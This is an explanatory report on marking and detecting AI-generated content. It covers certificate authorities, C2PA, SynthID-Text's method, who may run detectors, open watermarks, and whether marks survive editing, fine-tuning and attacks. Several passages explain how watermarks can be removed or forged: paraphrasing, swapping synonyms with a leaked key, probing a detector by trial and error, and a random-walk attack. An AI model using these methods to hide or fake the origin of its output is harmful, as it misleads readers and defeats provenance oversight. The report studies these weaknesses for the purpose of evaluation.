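In 2015 the five largest paid authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate covering one domain. In 2019 they charged an average of $185 for the same products. Free certificates became available because a newcomer gave them away, while the established sellers kept charging for theirs.

Small sites benefited most. In 2019, 35% of the million most popular sites with HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, used Let's Encrypt, compared with 5% of the top thousand.

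The market that resulted is still concentrated, as the figures from Aas and colleagues and from TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) show.

| Authority | Share of valid certificates, early 2019 | Share of certificates issued, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | 57% | 54.5% |
| Google Trust Services | Not among the 11 authorities listed | 13.5% |
| Sectigo (formerly Comodo) | 6% | 11.2% |
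| Amazon | 1% | 9.2% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because counting certificates issued favours authorities whose certificates expire quickly. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let’s Encrypt for websites* (2026) counts websites instead, and gives Let's Encrypt a market share of 64.1% in January 2026. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, dominates on any of these measures, and the four authorities in the table issue about 88% of certificates between them. Google, which runs Chrome's root store, owns the second largest authority.

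Website owners have little reason to mind this concentration, since the largest authority, Let's Encrypt, issues certificates for free. The concentration would matter more if Let's Encrypt failed or lost its funding.

Encryption spread quickly over the same period. Aas and colleagues report that the share of page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 72–95% in 2019. ISRG, using Firefox data, puts the worldwide share at below 30% before Let's Encrypt and about 80% now, with the United States close to 95%. The starting figure depends on who measured it and when. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives 39%.

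The most recent figures are for individual requests instead of page loads. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) found that 94.59% of requests on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, were encrypted in mid-2026. Among requests from humans rather than bots, the share was 98.9%.

Let's Encrypt was only partly responsible for the spread of HTTPS, and Aas, who directs it, doesn't claim otherwise. Browser makers had begun to show warnings on unencrypted pages, which gave every site a reason to get a certificate. Hosting companies such as Wix then used Let's Encrypt to switch on HTTPS for all their customers, most of whom probably never thought about certificates.

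Those warnings also explain why the browser makers' power did so little harm to small sites. The browser makers wanted the whole web encrypted, but they could hardly put warnings on millions of small sites for lacking a certificate that cost $178 a year, so it suited them for certificates to be cheap. C2PA's largest members may likewise want marking to be cheap if their goal is a mark on every AI image. They would have less reason to help make it cheap if the mark became a selling point for their own products.

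### Europe overrules the browsers

The European Union has intervened in browser makers' decisions about certificates. Its eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identity and signatures, provides for "qualified" website certificates from authorities that national governments supervise. For years browser makers gave these certificates no special treatment. Article 45 of the revised regulation, in force since May 2024, requires browsers to recognise them and show users the verified identity of the site's owner.

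Supporters argued that a few companies, most of them American, shouldn't decide which European authorities to trust, and that people have a right to know who runs a website. Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft in November 2023. They feared that a government could get a supervised authority to issue a false certificate and use it to intercept traffic, as the attackers had done in Iran. They also feared that browser makers couldn't then remove that authority.

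The final text is a compromise. Browser makers can still decide how they encrypt traffic and authenticate domains, and they may take precautionary measures against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach. But they have to notify the European Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate authority's status in place, it will ask the browser maker to end the measures.

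In the DigiNotar case, the Dutch government's first assurance about its own certificates turned out to be unfounded, and the government took a few days to say so. Under the new rules, Mozilla could still have blocked the certificates at once, but if the government had stood by its assurance, Mozilla would have faced an official request to trust them again.

For C2PA, Article 45 shows that a legislature can make checking tools accept signers that a list's keepers did not choose. If C2PA's committee ever shut out qualified small developers, the EU could do the same. But a power that lets in an unfairly excluded start-up can also let in a signer that a government favours for worse reasons.

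### Checking a domain, approving a product

AI developers can already get some certificates free, since SSL.com offers a basic C2PA certificate at no charge for the first year. The check that comes before the certificate is harder to automate. Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that the applicant controls a domain, which a machine can do in seconds, while C2PA has to judge whether a product handles its signing key and its records securely.

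Machines can do some of that, since a phone can report its own condition. But the assessment C2PA describes also covers the product's design. So far a person has to read that part, and a free certificate authority couldn't skip this step.

The review happens per product, not per certificate, so a hosting company could build a signing service like DigiCert's into its platform and switch it on for thousands of small developers, as Wix did with HTTPS. The developers would get trusted signatures at little cost, but they would depend on the host to keep its approval.

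C2PA could also make the review lighter, but phishing sites' use of free web certificates counts against this. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites now use HTTPS, many with certificates from Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues reply that certificate authorities are badly placed to police what websites contain. This defence is reasonable for web certificates, which only tie a key to a domain. It is weaker for Content Credentials, because a credential describes how a file was made, and that description is only as reliable as the product that wrote it.

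Strict review is easiest to justify for cameras, because a false camera record can make a fake pass as a real photograph. An AI generator's record marks a picture as synthetic, and fewer forgers would want to fake that. A forger could still use such a record to discredit genuine footage, but a quicker, mostly automated check seems easier to defend for generators than for cameras, and it would help small AI developers most.

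Some web certificates still required human review, and these remained paid products. An authority checks business registration documents before issuing an organisation-validated certificate, and checks more for an extended-validation one. In 2019 more than 83% of the hundred most popular sites used one of these two types, which made up only 18% of all trusted certificates. Small sites could do without them because browsers accepted every valid certificate and were dropping the visual signs that distinguished the expensive ones. Small developers could likewise do without the higher of C2PA's two assurance levels, as long as platforms treated both levels alike.

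### Code signing

Software publishers have never had an equivalent of Let's Encrypt. When someone downloads a program, Windows or macOS looks for a signature showing who published it, and may warn the user or block the program if there isn't one. To issue a code-signing certificate, an authority has to verify the publisher's identity, not just its control of a domain. Since June 2023, industry rules have also required publishers to keep their signing keys in certified hardware, either their own or a cloud provider's.

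Let's Encrypt does not issue code-signing certificates, and commercial authorities typically charge a few hundred dollars a year for them. Mac developers need a certificate from Apple, whose developer programme normally costs $99 a year. Apple thus controls the trust list, issues the certificates, and sells software that competes with its applicants' products.

In most respects, this is closer to C2PA's situation than web certificates are. Both kinds of signature travel with a file, and both depend on a key the signer must protect and an assessment that a machine can't fully carry out. If C2PA follows this pattern, approval will keep requiring money and time for as long as the system exists.

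Yet small software companies have survived code signing. A few hundred dollars a year is a minor expense for a business with paying customers, and a five-person company selling an image generator could probably afford a similar fee. Volunteers are worse off, though some open-source projects get free signatures from the SignPath Foundation, which checks that a program was built from its public source code and signs it under the foundation's name. A similar body could sign images from an open-source generator that runs on a server. It could do much less for a model that people download and run themselves, since they can leave the signature out.

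## Who can detect a watermark

Anyone can check the signature on a Content Credential because the developer publishes the public key and keeps only the signing key secret. Most watermarks have no separate public key for checking. Anyone who can detect the mark can usually learn to forge or remove it, so developers keep their detectors private or limit access to them. For example, Google DeepMind published its SynthID-Text method in *Nature* in 2024 and kept only the keys secret.

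### How SynthID-Text works

A language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every token) a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. For example, it might continue "After the storm, the streets were" with "flooded" or "underwater". SynthID-Text keeps the probabilities the same but replaces the source of the randomness.

1. The software combines the watermark key with the last few words to compute a seed. The same key and the same words always give the same seed.
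2. It uses the seed to give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the scores look like coin flips.
3. The model draws two candidates, using its normal probabilities. The one with the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random.
4. The winner joins the text, and the process starts again with a new seed and new scores.

If "flooded" scores 1 and "underwater" scores 0, the text continues with "flooded". After a different opening, "underwater" might win. The full method runs a knockout tournament among more candidates, with new scores in each round. *SynthID-Text Interactive Tool*, a demonstration by the AI-detection company Originality.ai, shows a simplified version with made-up values.

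Readers shouldn't notice a difference, since both candidates came from the model's own probabilities and the coin flips favour neither in the long run. Google DeepMind tested this by serving watermarked text to some Gemini users. Those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant change, according to Anthropic, which uses a version of the method.

To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the model or the prompt. It recomputes the seed at each word, looks up the score of the word that appears, and averages the scores over the whole text. Human writing should average about 0.5, because a person who doesn't know the key picks high-scoring and low-scoring words equally often.

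Watermarked text should average more than 0.5. When the two candidates are different words, the winner scores 0 only if both do, which happens a quarter of the time, so these words average 0.75. But the model often gives one word such a high probability that it draws that word twice, and these words still average 0.5. If the candidates differ for 40% of the words, the whole text averages 0.6.

Whether 0.6 is convincing depends on the length of the text. The z-score used earlier to count favoured tokens works here too. For an average over n words, it becomes

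z = (average − 0.5) / (0.5 / √n)

At 200 words, the standard error is about 0.035, so an average of 0.6 is 2.8 standard errors above chance. At 800 words, the same average is 5.7 standard errors above chance. Quadrupling the text only doubles the z-score, but it makes false alarms much rarer. About one human text in 430 would score at least 2.8 by luck, compared with about one in 130 million for 5.7. A university that checked 10,000 human-written answers of 200 words, and treated a score of 2.8 or more as proof, would wrongly accuse about 23 students. With a cut-off of 4.0, the detector would need about 400 words to catch a typical marked text.

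This assumes that the model chose every word. If a person wrote nine-tenths of the text, the average falls to 0.51, and reaching 4.0 would take about 40,000 words. Anthropic says that when Claude only lightly proofreads a text, too few of the words may be Claude's for the watermark to be detected. The watermark is also weaker in factual passages and code. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", there is only one right continuation, so the scores cannot affect which word the model picks.

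### Why developers keep detectors closed

If Anthropic published its key, a forger could use it with any free language model to produce text that Anthropic's detector would attribute to Claude. Someone who wanted to hide Claude's involvement could use the key to find synonyms that score 0 and swap them in until the average score fell to 0.5.

A developer can keep the key private and still let the public submit texts or images for checking. Attackers can then use the detector to remove the mark by trial and error, especially if it returns an exact score instead of yes or no. OpenAI therefore strictly limits how often other software can query its detector, and tells users not to query it repeatedly to remove or evade a watermark. Google sets daily limits on its public detector and bans bulk checking by software, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*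 (Rijo, 2026).

Restricting access to a detector makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. For instance, adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it can remove a watermark without access to the detector.

The restrictions also affect people with honest reasons to check for a watermark. In 2026, a developer who runs a small game company in the EU asked on Google's developer forum whether text from the Gemini API is watermarked. The company generates its game scenes with Gemini, and the AI Act requires it to mark them unless it can rely on Google's marking. In the thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a Google representative answered that the text was not watermarked and that Google had no plans to change this. The same representative later corrected the answer and said that the text was watermarked.

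The developer could not test either answer, because Google offered no public detector for Gemini's text. Another developer, who provides a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain, complained that the replies contradicted each other and asked for written confirmation. Google later referred them to its compliance pages and said that forum replies were not legal advice. Small firms therefore had a legal duty that depended on a fact only Google could check, and which Google's staff had at first stated incorrectly.

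### An open method without an open detector

Google gives away the SynthID-Text code, including a detector. Google DeepMind (2024) said it had designed the method to work with most text generators and wanted other developers to build it into their models. A five-person company that runs its own model can choose a key, mark its text and check it without asking Google. But the last reply in the forum thread explained that the free detector works only for people who run their own models and manage their own keys. It can't recognise text from Gemini or Claude without Google's or Anthropic's key.

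The five-person company controls its own detector, but nobody else's tool checks for its mark. A shared service could hold the keys of many small developers and test each text against all of them, but each added key raises the chance of a false match. With a cut-off of 4.0, a human-written text has about a one in 32,000 chance of matching a given key, but about a 3% chance of matching at least one of a thousand keys. To bring the total risk back to one in 32,000, the service would have to raise the cut-off to about 5.4. In the worked example, it would then need about 730 words of marked text instead of 400.

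That is a real drawback, but it hardly justifies leaving small developers out. The harder problem is finding an operator for the service that developers would trust with their keys, since a leak would let forgers imitate every developer's watermark.

### Public-key watermarks

Cryptographers have proposed watermarks that anyone can check but only the developer can make. In one design for text, the model first writes an opening passage normally. The software signs a hash of that passage with the developer's secret key and hides the signature in the text that follows. To hide each bit of the signature, the model writes a few words, which a public formula turns into a 0 or a 1. If the result doesn't match that bit, the model tries different words. This takes two attempts on average. A reader's software can recover the bits with the same formula, then check the signature with the developer's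 public key.

This protects against forgery, because someone with the public key still can't produce a new signature. No company has to answer detection queries either, so none can refuse a journalist or a competitor. That would be a large improvement for AI developers worried about Google's control of detection.

The main drawback is the amount of text required. A common type of signature has 512 bits, so at four words per bit it would need 2,048 words plus the opening passage, far more than most chatbot answers contain. The signature is also fragile, because a single wrong bit makes it invalid, whereas an edited SynthID-Text passage loses its signal gradually. Error-correcting codes can repair some damage, but they require even more text. Anyone can also run the check as often as they like, so someone trying to remove the mark can see at once whether they have succeeded.

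Image watermarks can hold more data. According to the review in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), the open watermark InvisMark holds 256 bits and an enlarged version of Meta's Video Seal holds 1,024. A 512-bit signature would fit in the enlarged Video Seal but not in InvisMark. The signature would also have to cover some description of the picture that survives resizing and compression, or a forger could copy it from one picture to another.

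Public-key watermarks would not remove gatekeepers entirely. A reader still has to know that a public key belongs to a particular developer, which brings back the need for certificates and trust lists.

Some ways of checking text do not need a watermark key. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) sorts the techniques into watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging and AI-text detection. With logging, a developer keeps a record of its model's output and compares submitted text with it, so the developer still controls the answer. AI-text detection does not depend on the developer. Software such as Pangram looks for phrasing that AI models tend to use, so it needs no key and can be tried on text from large and small developers' models.

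### Google and its SynthID partners

Google's SynthID has the most prominent adopters of any watermark for images, audio and video. The first partner was the chipmaker NVIDIA, which agreed in early 2025 to mark videos from its Cosmos models (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. Apple (2026) announced in June that photos edited with its AI tools and pictures from its Image Playground app would carry the mark. ElevenLabs and the Korean internet company Kakao are also partners (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). By October 2026 Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*).

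For more than a year, Google limited its SynthID Detector website to selected users. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* required applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to use a corporate email address. Google opened the site to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). This weakens the argument that Google uses detection to favour its partners, because a small developer or an ordinary reader can now check a file for free.

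Users need an account with Google, Apple or OpenAI. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google confirmed there were no other ways to log in. According to Rijo, the site also keeps a fingerprint of every upload for 24 hours, which might worry a journalist with a sensitive picture.

The site finds marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and Google says that Apple will follow soon. ElevenLabs is not on the list, although Google counts it as a partner. The other detectors cover less:

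| Detector | What it finds | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | SynthID in images, audio and video from four companies | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| Gemini app | SynthID in media from Google's own tools | Gemini users |
| OpenAI's checking page | OpenAI's marks in images, audio and PDFs | The public |
| OpenAI's detection API | OpenAI's marks in images and audio | API customers, within rate limits |
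| Anthropic's text detector | Claude's text watermark | Approved organisations |
| Detector for Gemini's text | SynthID in Gemini's text | No public access |

Google can therefore recognise some of its partners' marks, while OpenAI's public checker covers only OpenAI's own. It is less clear who holds the partners' keys. Google doesn't explain in its announcements whether OpenAI has a separate key, or whether Google could still detect OpenAI's marks if the partnership ended. Google, OpenAI and Apple also announced their partnerships without giving a price or licence terms, or describing how a small developer could apply for a partnership.

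The list of partners is weak evidence about whether Google shuts small firms out of SynthID. ElevenLabs is much smaller than Apple or NVIDIA, so Google doesn't reserve SynthID for the largest companies, but no partner is nearly as small as a five-person start-up. Published terms that a small firm could meet would be strong evidence that Google doesn't exclude small firms, and a pattern of refusals would be strong evidence that it does.

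A small developer can get SynthID marks by building its product on a partner's model. Images from OpenAI's API carry the watermark, so a start-up that resells them has a mark that Google's detector recognises, without having to negotiate for it. A start-up that trains its own image model cannot get the mark this way. If customers or platforms came to demand a recognised watermark, small developers would have a reason to rent a model from a large company instead of competing with it.

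Google also has a detection service for businesses that works differently. It looks for irregular pixels, noise patterns and other traces of generation, according to Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images*. The documentation doesn't mention SynthID, and the service is meant to identify images from other companies' models as well as Google's. It is in private preview, and companies have to apply for access. Shutterstock, Snap and Canva were among the early testers, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API*.

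This kind of detector could make it matter less if a small developer doesn't watermark its images, since a platform could still recognise many of them as AI-made. But it can mistake real photographs for AI-made ones, and Google Cloud warns customers not to take content down based on the detector's result alone.

### Anthropic's text detector

Anthropic uses its own key for SynthID-Text, so Google's published code does not let Google detect Claude's text. Anthropic limits access to its detector. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the kinds of organisation that may apply, including regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Anthropic ties this list to its commitments under the EU's code of practice. It also gives access to selected businesses that have to check marks on their own Claude output,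 and plans to widen access over time.

The list covers many of the people with a public interest in checking, but not everyone affected by the result. A university can apply for access and test a student's essay, but the student doesn't appear to qualify, even though they might want to contest the finding or check the essay before handing it in. Anyone can use Anthropic's free Content Checker, but it only reads the Content Credentials on files.

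A business that builds on Claude also relies on Anthropic to find out how reliable the watermark is. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But on some older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. A customer could test for this with access to the detector, but would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's documentation.

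The watermark doesn't obviously help Anthropic sell Claude, since some users already dislike it. Anthropic would gain an advantage later if schools or publishers started to require text that a known detector could check. In October 2026 OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU, so there may soon be several such detectors, each with its own rules for access.

### Open-licence watermarks

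A small developer that can't or doesn't want to join SynthID can choose among free watermarks for images, audio and video. In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues at Original Pictures Technologies compared 12 of these methods, testing 25 configurations for images, seven for audio and seven for video. They designed their tests around the needs of a service that uses watermarks to recover lost C2PA records.

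The comparison measured robustness by checking whether the mark in each file could still be read after 32 routine changes, such as cropping, resizing and compression. It also measured how visible or audible the marks were, and how often the detectors fired on unmarked files. These tests cover ordinary sharing, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

Meta's Pixel Seal gave the best balance for images and video, and its AudioSeal did best for audio. Both passed the licence check required for ranking. The leading free alternatives to Google's watermark therefore come from another incumbent. This matters less than it would if Meta offered them as a service, because developers can keep running a downloaded model without Meta's help.

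TrustMark, developed at Adobe, had a much higher false alarm rate. Depending on the version, its standard detector wrongly flagged 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. The detector accepts any message that its error-correcting code can decode, and the random bits it reads from an unmarked image sometimes form such a message.

Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend testing for one expected message instead. If a start-up always embeds the same 100 bits, an unmarked picture will match about 50 of them by luck, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching 74 or more. Shorter messages tolerate less damage, since at least 30 bits of a 32-bit message have to match for the same level of confidence. The checker must also know which message to expect, so someone has to keep a list of developers and their messages.

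Licences were another obstacle. A company can use a model commercially only if the licences for both the code and the trained weights allow it, and the two sometimes differ. Some watermark models had no licence for their weights. A large developer can negotiate permission or train a replacement, but a small one may have to choose another method.

The drawback of that choice is clearest for fingerprints, which are short descriptions computed from a picture and matched against a registry. The best fingerprints relied on training data restricted to non-commercial use and detected up to 75.5% of altered images. The best one with a permissive licence detected 65.0% at the same very low rate of false matches.

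Fingerprints need no change to the picture, so they can help when a watermark fails. But in tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, at least one of the two methods worked on only 69% of the altered images. The two methods can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed 62% of images enough that ISCC, an open fingerprint standard, no longer matched them to the original. Some files also gave different watermark bits on different types of processor, so two honest checkers could disagree about the same picture.

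It is hard to say whether SynthID is better than these alternatives. In Google's own tests, with false alarms held to 0.1%, the version for partners found 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging edits, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Rijo notes that these figures don't come from the public detector. The October benchmark covered only openly available models, so it didn't include SynthID. If Google's lead is real, partners may be choosing SynthID because it is the better product.

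C2PA offers a way to recognise open watermarks without Google. Its list of methods for linking a file to its record contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints in September 2026. The watermark only has to carry an identifier, and the signature on the recovered record shows who made the picture. A forger could copy the identifier onto another picture, but the checker could see that the record described a different image. If many small developers used the same open watermark with different identifiers, a platform could find all their marks with one detector.

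## How long watermarks last, in hosted and open-weight models

A shared detector helps only if the mark is still there when a platform checks the file. A watermark's robustness is how well it survives editing, compression and deliberate attacks. Robustness is easiest to study in hosted models, which a developer runs on its own servers. Users receive only the finished picture or text, so they can alter the output but not the step that marks it.

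Users of an open-weight model can alter the model too. Its watermark therefore also needs durability, which means surviving changes to the model's weights.

### Pictures, sound and video

The better image watermarks usually survive routine changes to an image. Kazempourradi and colleagues applied 14 such changes to 85 marked images, and every watermark that qualified for their ranking survived compression, resizing, blurring and changes in brightness. After a common level of JPEG compression, Pixel Seal's detector read 98.8% of the hidden bits correctly, and every image passed the test for whether it carried an expected message.

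Reading an unknown message is harder. All 256 bits were correct in only 31.8% of those compressed images. A platform needs the exact identifier to look up a C2PA record, so the watermark would have to be stronger or use an error-correcting code.

The methods differed more under cropping. When only the middle quarter of the picture remained, the detectors for TrustMark and Video Seal did no better than guessing. Pixel Seal's detector still read 82.6% of the bits correctly, well above the 65% that the test for an expected message requires.

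Developers can make a mark stronger, but viewers may then notice it. In a test with six video clips, Pixel Seal and Video Seal at their default strength each fell short on one clip after compression. Doubling the strength fixed this but made the added pattern visibly coarser. Raising Video Seal's strength much further made the mark less robust, because compression also damages strong patterns and the detector had never trained on one that strong.

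Results for audio watermarks depend heavily on which tests a researcher chooses. Two versions of Meta's AudioSeal performed almost identically after MP3 compression. After a conversion that kept only telephone-quality sound, one version's detector still read 99.9% of the bits, while the other's did no better than chance. *SoK* (2025), a survey led from the University of Hawaii, put 22 audio schemes through a much harsher set of tests, with 22 types of attack in 109 configurations, and no scheme withstood them all.

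AI editing tools redraw much of a picture, which could damage a watermark more than compression does. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight watermarks that work with the random noise from which many image generators start. Five AI editors made ordinary changes, such as swapping an object or changing the style, without trying to remove the mark. Each edited picture then went through seven further distortions, one at a time. The detectors had a target false positive rate of 1%.

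| Watermark | Detected after the AI edit | Detected after the edit and one more distortion (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99–100% |

The ranges show how much the results varied between editors. In a separate test, five edits in a row reduced detection of Tree-Ring from 98% to 6%, while five of the other methods stayed at 100%. The developer of a hosted model can therefore get a mark that survives ordinary AI editing if it picks the right method. Lee and Cho did not test attacks designed to remove the mark.

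### Text

Light edits don't hide a text watermark completely. *ByteMark* (2026) tested this by deleting each word of a marked text with a probability of 15%. For both SynthID-Text and KGW, a scheme that makes a model favour part of its vocabulary, a detector still scored a random marked text above a random human one at least 99.8% of the time.

That figure makes the watermarks look more robust than they are in use, because a real detector has a fixed cut-off. In the earlier worked example, 800 words of marked text had an average score of 0.6 and a z-score of 5.7. If the seed for each word depends on the four words before it, deleting a word also spoils the scores of the next four. After the deletions, about 680 words remain, and only 52% of them (0.85⁴) still follow the same four words. The average drops to about 0.55 and the z-score to 2.7, well below the cut-off of 4.0. The text would still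 usually outscore human writing, but the detector would not report a watermark. The full SynthID-Text method has a stronger signal than this simplified version, but *ByteMark* gives the same warning about cut-offs.

Paraphrasing does much more damage. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a test in which software paraphrased marked texts. Detectors found SynthID in 59 texts before paraphrasing and in one afterwards. For KGW and a related scheme called Unigram, none of the detected marks survived.

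But those detectors had found only 17% to 30% of the marked texts before any paraphrasing, so the marks were already weak. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which SynthID's detection rate fell to 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. The damage is probably less complete than the headline result suggests, but still severe.

The amount of rewriting explains why. According to *MarkTune* (2025), two settings of an automatic paraphraser changed 46% and 76% of the tokens in SynthID text, and translating the text into another language and back changed 39%. Even at 39%, if the changes fell at random, fewer than one in ten tokens would survive with the four tokens before it also unchanged. Real rewriting leaves some phrases whole, which preserves a little more of the signal.

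Many people paraphrase and translate text for innocent reasons. A student who drafts an essay with one chatbot and asks another to polish it could erase the first one's watermark without knowing it was there.

### Can any watermark resist a determined attacker?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark "strong" if an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase it without clearly making the output worse. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible.

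The main assumptions are that the attacker can judge whether an output is still good and can make small random changes that often leave it good. A series of such changes must also be able to turn one good output into almost any other.

If so, an attacker who makes enough changes and rejects any that lower the quality ends up with something close to a random choice from all the good answers. Only a small share of those answers can count as watermarked, because otherwise the detector would constantly flag unmarked work, so the final answer is very likely to pass as unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the watermark key, or even need to know which scheme the developer used. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on three text watermarks and on image watermarks.

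The argument is weakest where quality is hard to judge. Checking that a long legal analysis is still correct after hundreds of small changes is much harder than checking that a short poem is still decent. The attack also takes effort, and someone with tools good enough to judge and rewrite the text may have little need for the watermarked model. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, which seems right.

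A developer can make the more modest promise that a watermark will survive a given amount of damage. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) shows that this promise has a limit too, because no watermark can stay reliable once more than half of its encoded bits have been scrambled. Unmarked content matches about half of any message by chance, so a detector that tolerated that many errors would accept almost anything as watermarked.

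The usual reply is that most people never attack a watermark. Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID's image watermark to withstand changes that people can easily make on a computer or phone, and evaluated it on 30 of them. If a marking rule is meant to label the large number of AI images that people share casually, a watermark that survives cropping and compression is enough.

This is a good reply for images. It is weaker for text, because people routinely paraphrase, and paraphrasing is an effective way to remove the watermark. It also assumes something about how people behave that robustness tests can't confirm. And someone determined to avoid a watermark can use a model that doesn't add one, which is easier than attacking the watermark.

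### Why open weights are different

SynthID-Text adds its watermark as each word is selected. When people download a model, their own software selects the words, and they can leave out the watermarking step. They can avoid image watermarks too. A user who runs an image generator on their own computer controls the starting noise, so even the marks that did best in Lee and Cho's tests offer no protection there. Pixel Seal is a separate program that the user can choose not to run.

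Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable any safety tool that sits outside the model, and that a developer can't recall an open-weight model. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its hosted GPT-4o model in 2025, but it couldn't do the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. If somebody learned to forge a watermark, the developer of a hosted model could change the key that day, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model would keep producing the old mark.

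A downloaded model marks its output without an extra step only if the developer has built the watermark into the weights. Few developers seem to do this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and for several popular image and video generators, and found no mention of provenance techniques. The language models included ones from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Developers might use such techniques without reporting them, but their absence from the reports suggests that even the largest companies had no established method.

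### Three ways to put a mark in the weights

One approach changes the model's output biases. Before a language model picks a word, it scores every word in its vocabulary. The developer can add a small secret number to each score, positive for some words and negative for others, so the model slightly overuses the words with positive numbers. To check a text, the developer averages the secret numbers of the words in it.

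But most open models have no place for these numbers. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral leave out the output bias. A developer would have to add a new component, which users could easily find and delete.

Another approach is distillation. The developer trains a "student" model to copy the text or next-word probabilities of a "teacher" model that has an ordinary watermarking step, such as KGW. The student learns the teacher's bias toward certain words and keeps it when it runs without the watermarking step. The developer can use the same detector for both models.

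The student doesn't learn the pattern perfectly. In one experiment by Xue and colleagues, a detector scored a random text from the teacher above a random unmarked text 99% of the time, but a random text from the student only 84% of the time. Training with a stronger mark raises the student's score but makes its writing somewhat worse.

A developer can also alter the existing weights directly. A scheme called GaussMark adds small secret random numbers to a chosen group of weights, with no further training. To check a text, the developer calculates how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely, and tests whether that direction lines up with the secret numbers:

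Z = (ε · g) / (σ‖g‖)

Here ε is the list of secret numbers, σ is their typical size, and g is the direction of change. Z should be close to zero for unmarked text, and a large positive value indicates the watermark.

GaussMark adds no component that a user could delete, but checking is slow because the developer has to run the text through the model. According to Xue and colleagues, the check also requires the original prompt, which a platform checking a post wouldn't have. *MarkTune* describes a newer watermark of this general type that stayed easier to detect than GaussMark at every level of text editing tested.

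Image generators have an equivalent. Many end with a decoder, which turns the model's internal representation into pixels. Stable Signature, a method covered in Fernandez's thesis, trains the decoder so that every picture it produces contains a chosen message.

### Testing durability

People rarely use an open-weight model as its developer released it. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that a watermark for such a model has to survive the changes users routinely make to the model, even when nobody is trying to remove the watermark. They call this requirement durability, and support it with a count of almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads.

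They tested four kinds of change. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, so the model fits on a cheaper computer. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Merging blends the weights of two models, and fine-tuning trains the model further on new text.

They marked the model Llama 2 7B in five ways, made each change, and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of passages in which the detector found the mark, at a false positive rate of 5%. For quantisation and pruning, it shows the worst result among the techniques tested. KTH, another text watermark, uses a secret random sequence to guide the choice of words.

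| Change to the model | Distilled KGW | Distilled KTH | Output bias | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98% | 77% | 98% | 95% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98% | 76% | Not tested | 91% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 15% | 93% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 51% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 23% | 29% |

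A detector with this cut-off would flag about 5% of unmarked passages, so the KTH results after fine-tuning are little better than chance. With 100 passages per test, differences of a few points could be noise, but the drop from 99% to 22% is too large to be noise.

Quantisation and pruning are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, and they also preserve the watermark. Fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour, and after only 500 steps on web text, no watermarking method scored above 48%. A lighter form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, damaged the watermarks less, especially when the new text was about maths.

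The output-bias method held up well under merging, but only because its extra component survived, with a weaker signal. Users could still delete that component. Gloaguen and colleagues also tried their own version of distilled KGW, which avoided the weights that fine-tuning had changed most in an earlier trial. It did slightly better than the original after merging and no better after fine-tuning on web text. They concluded that no current method was durable.

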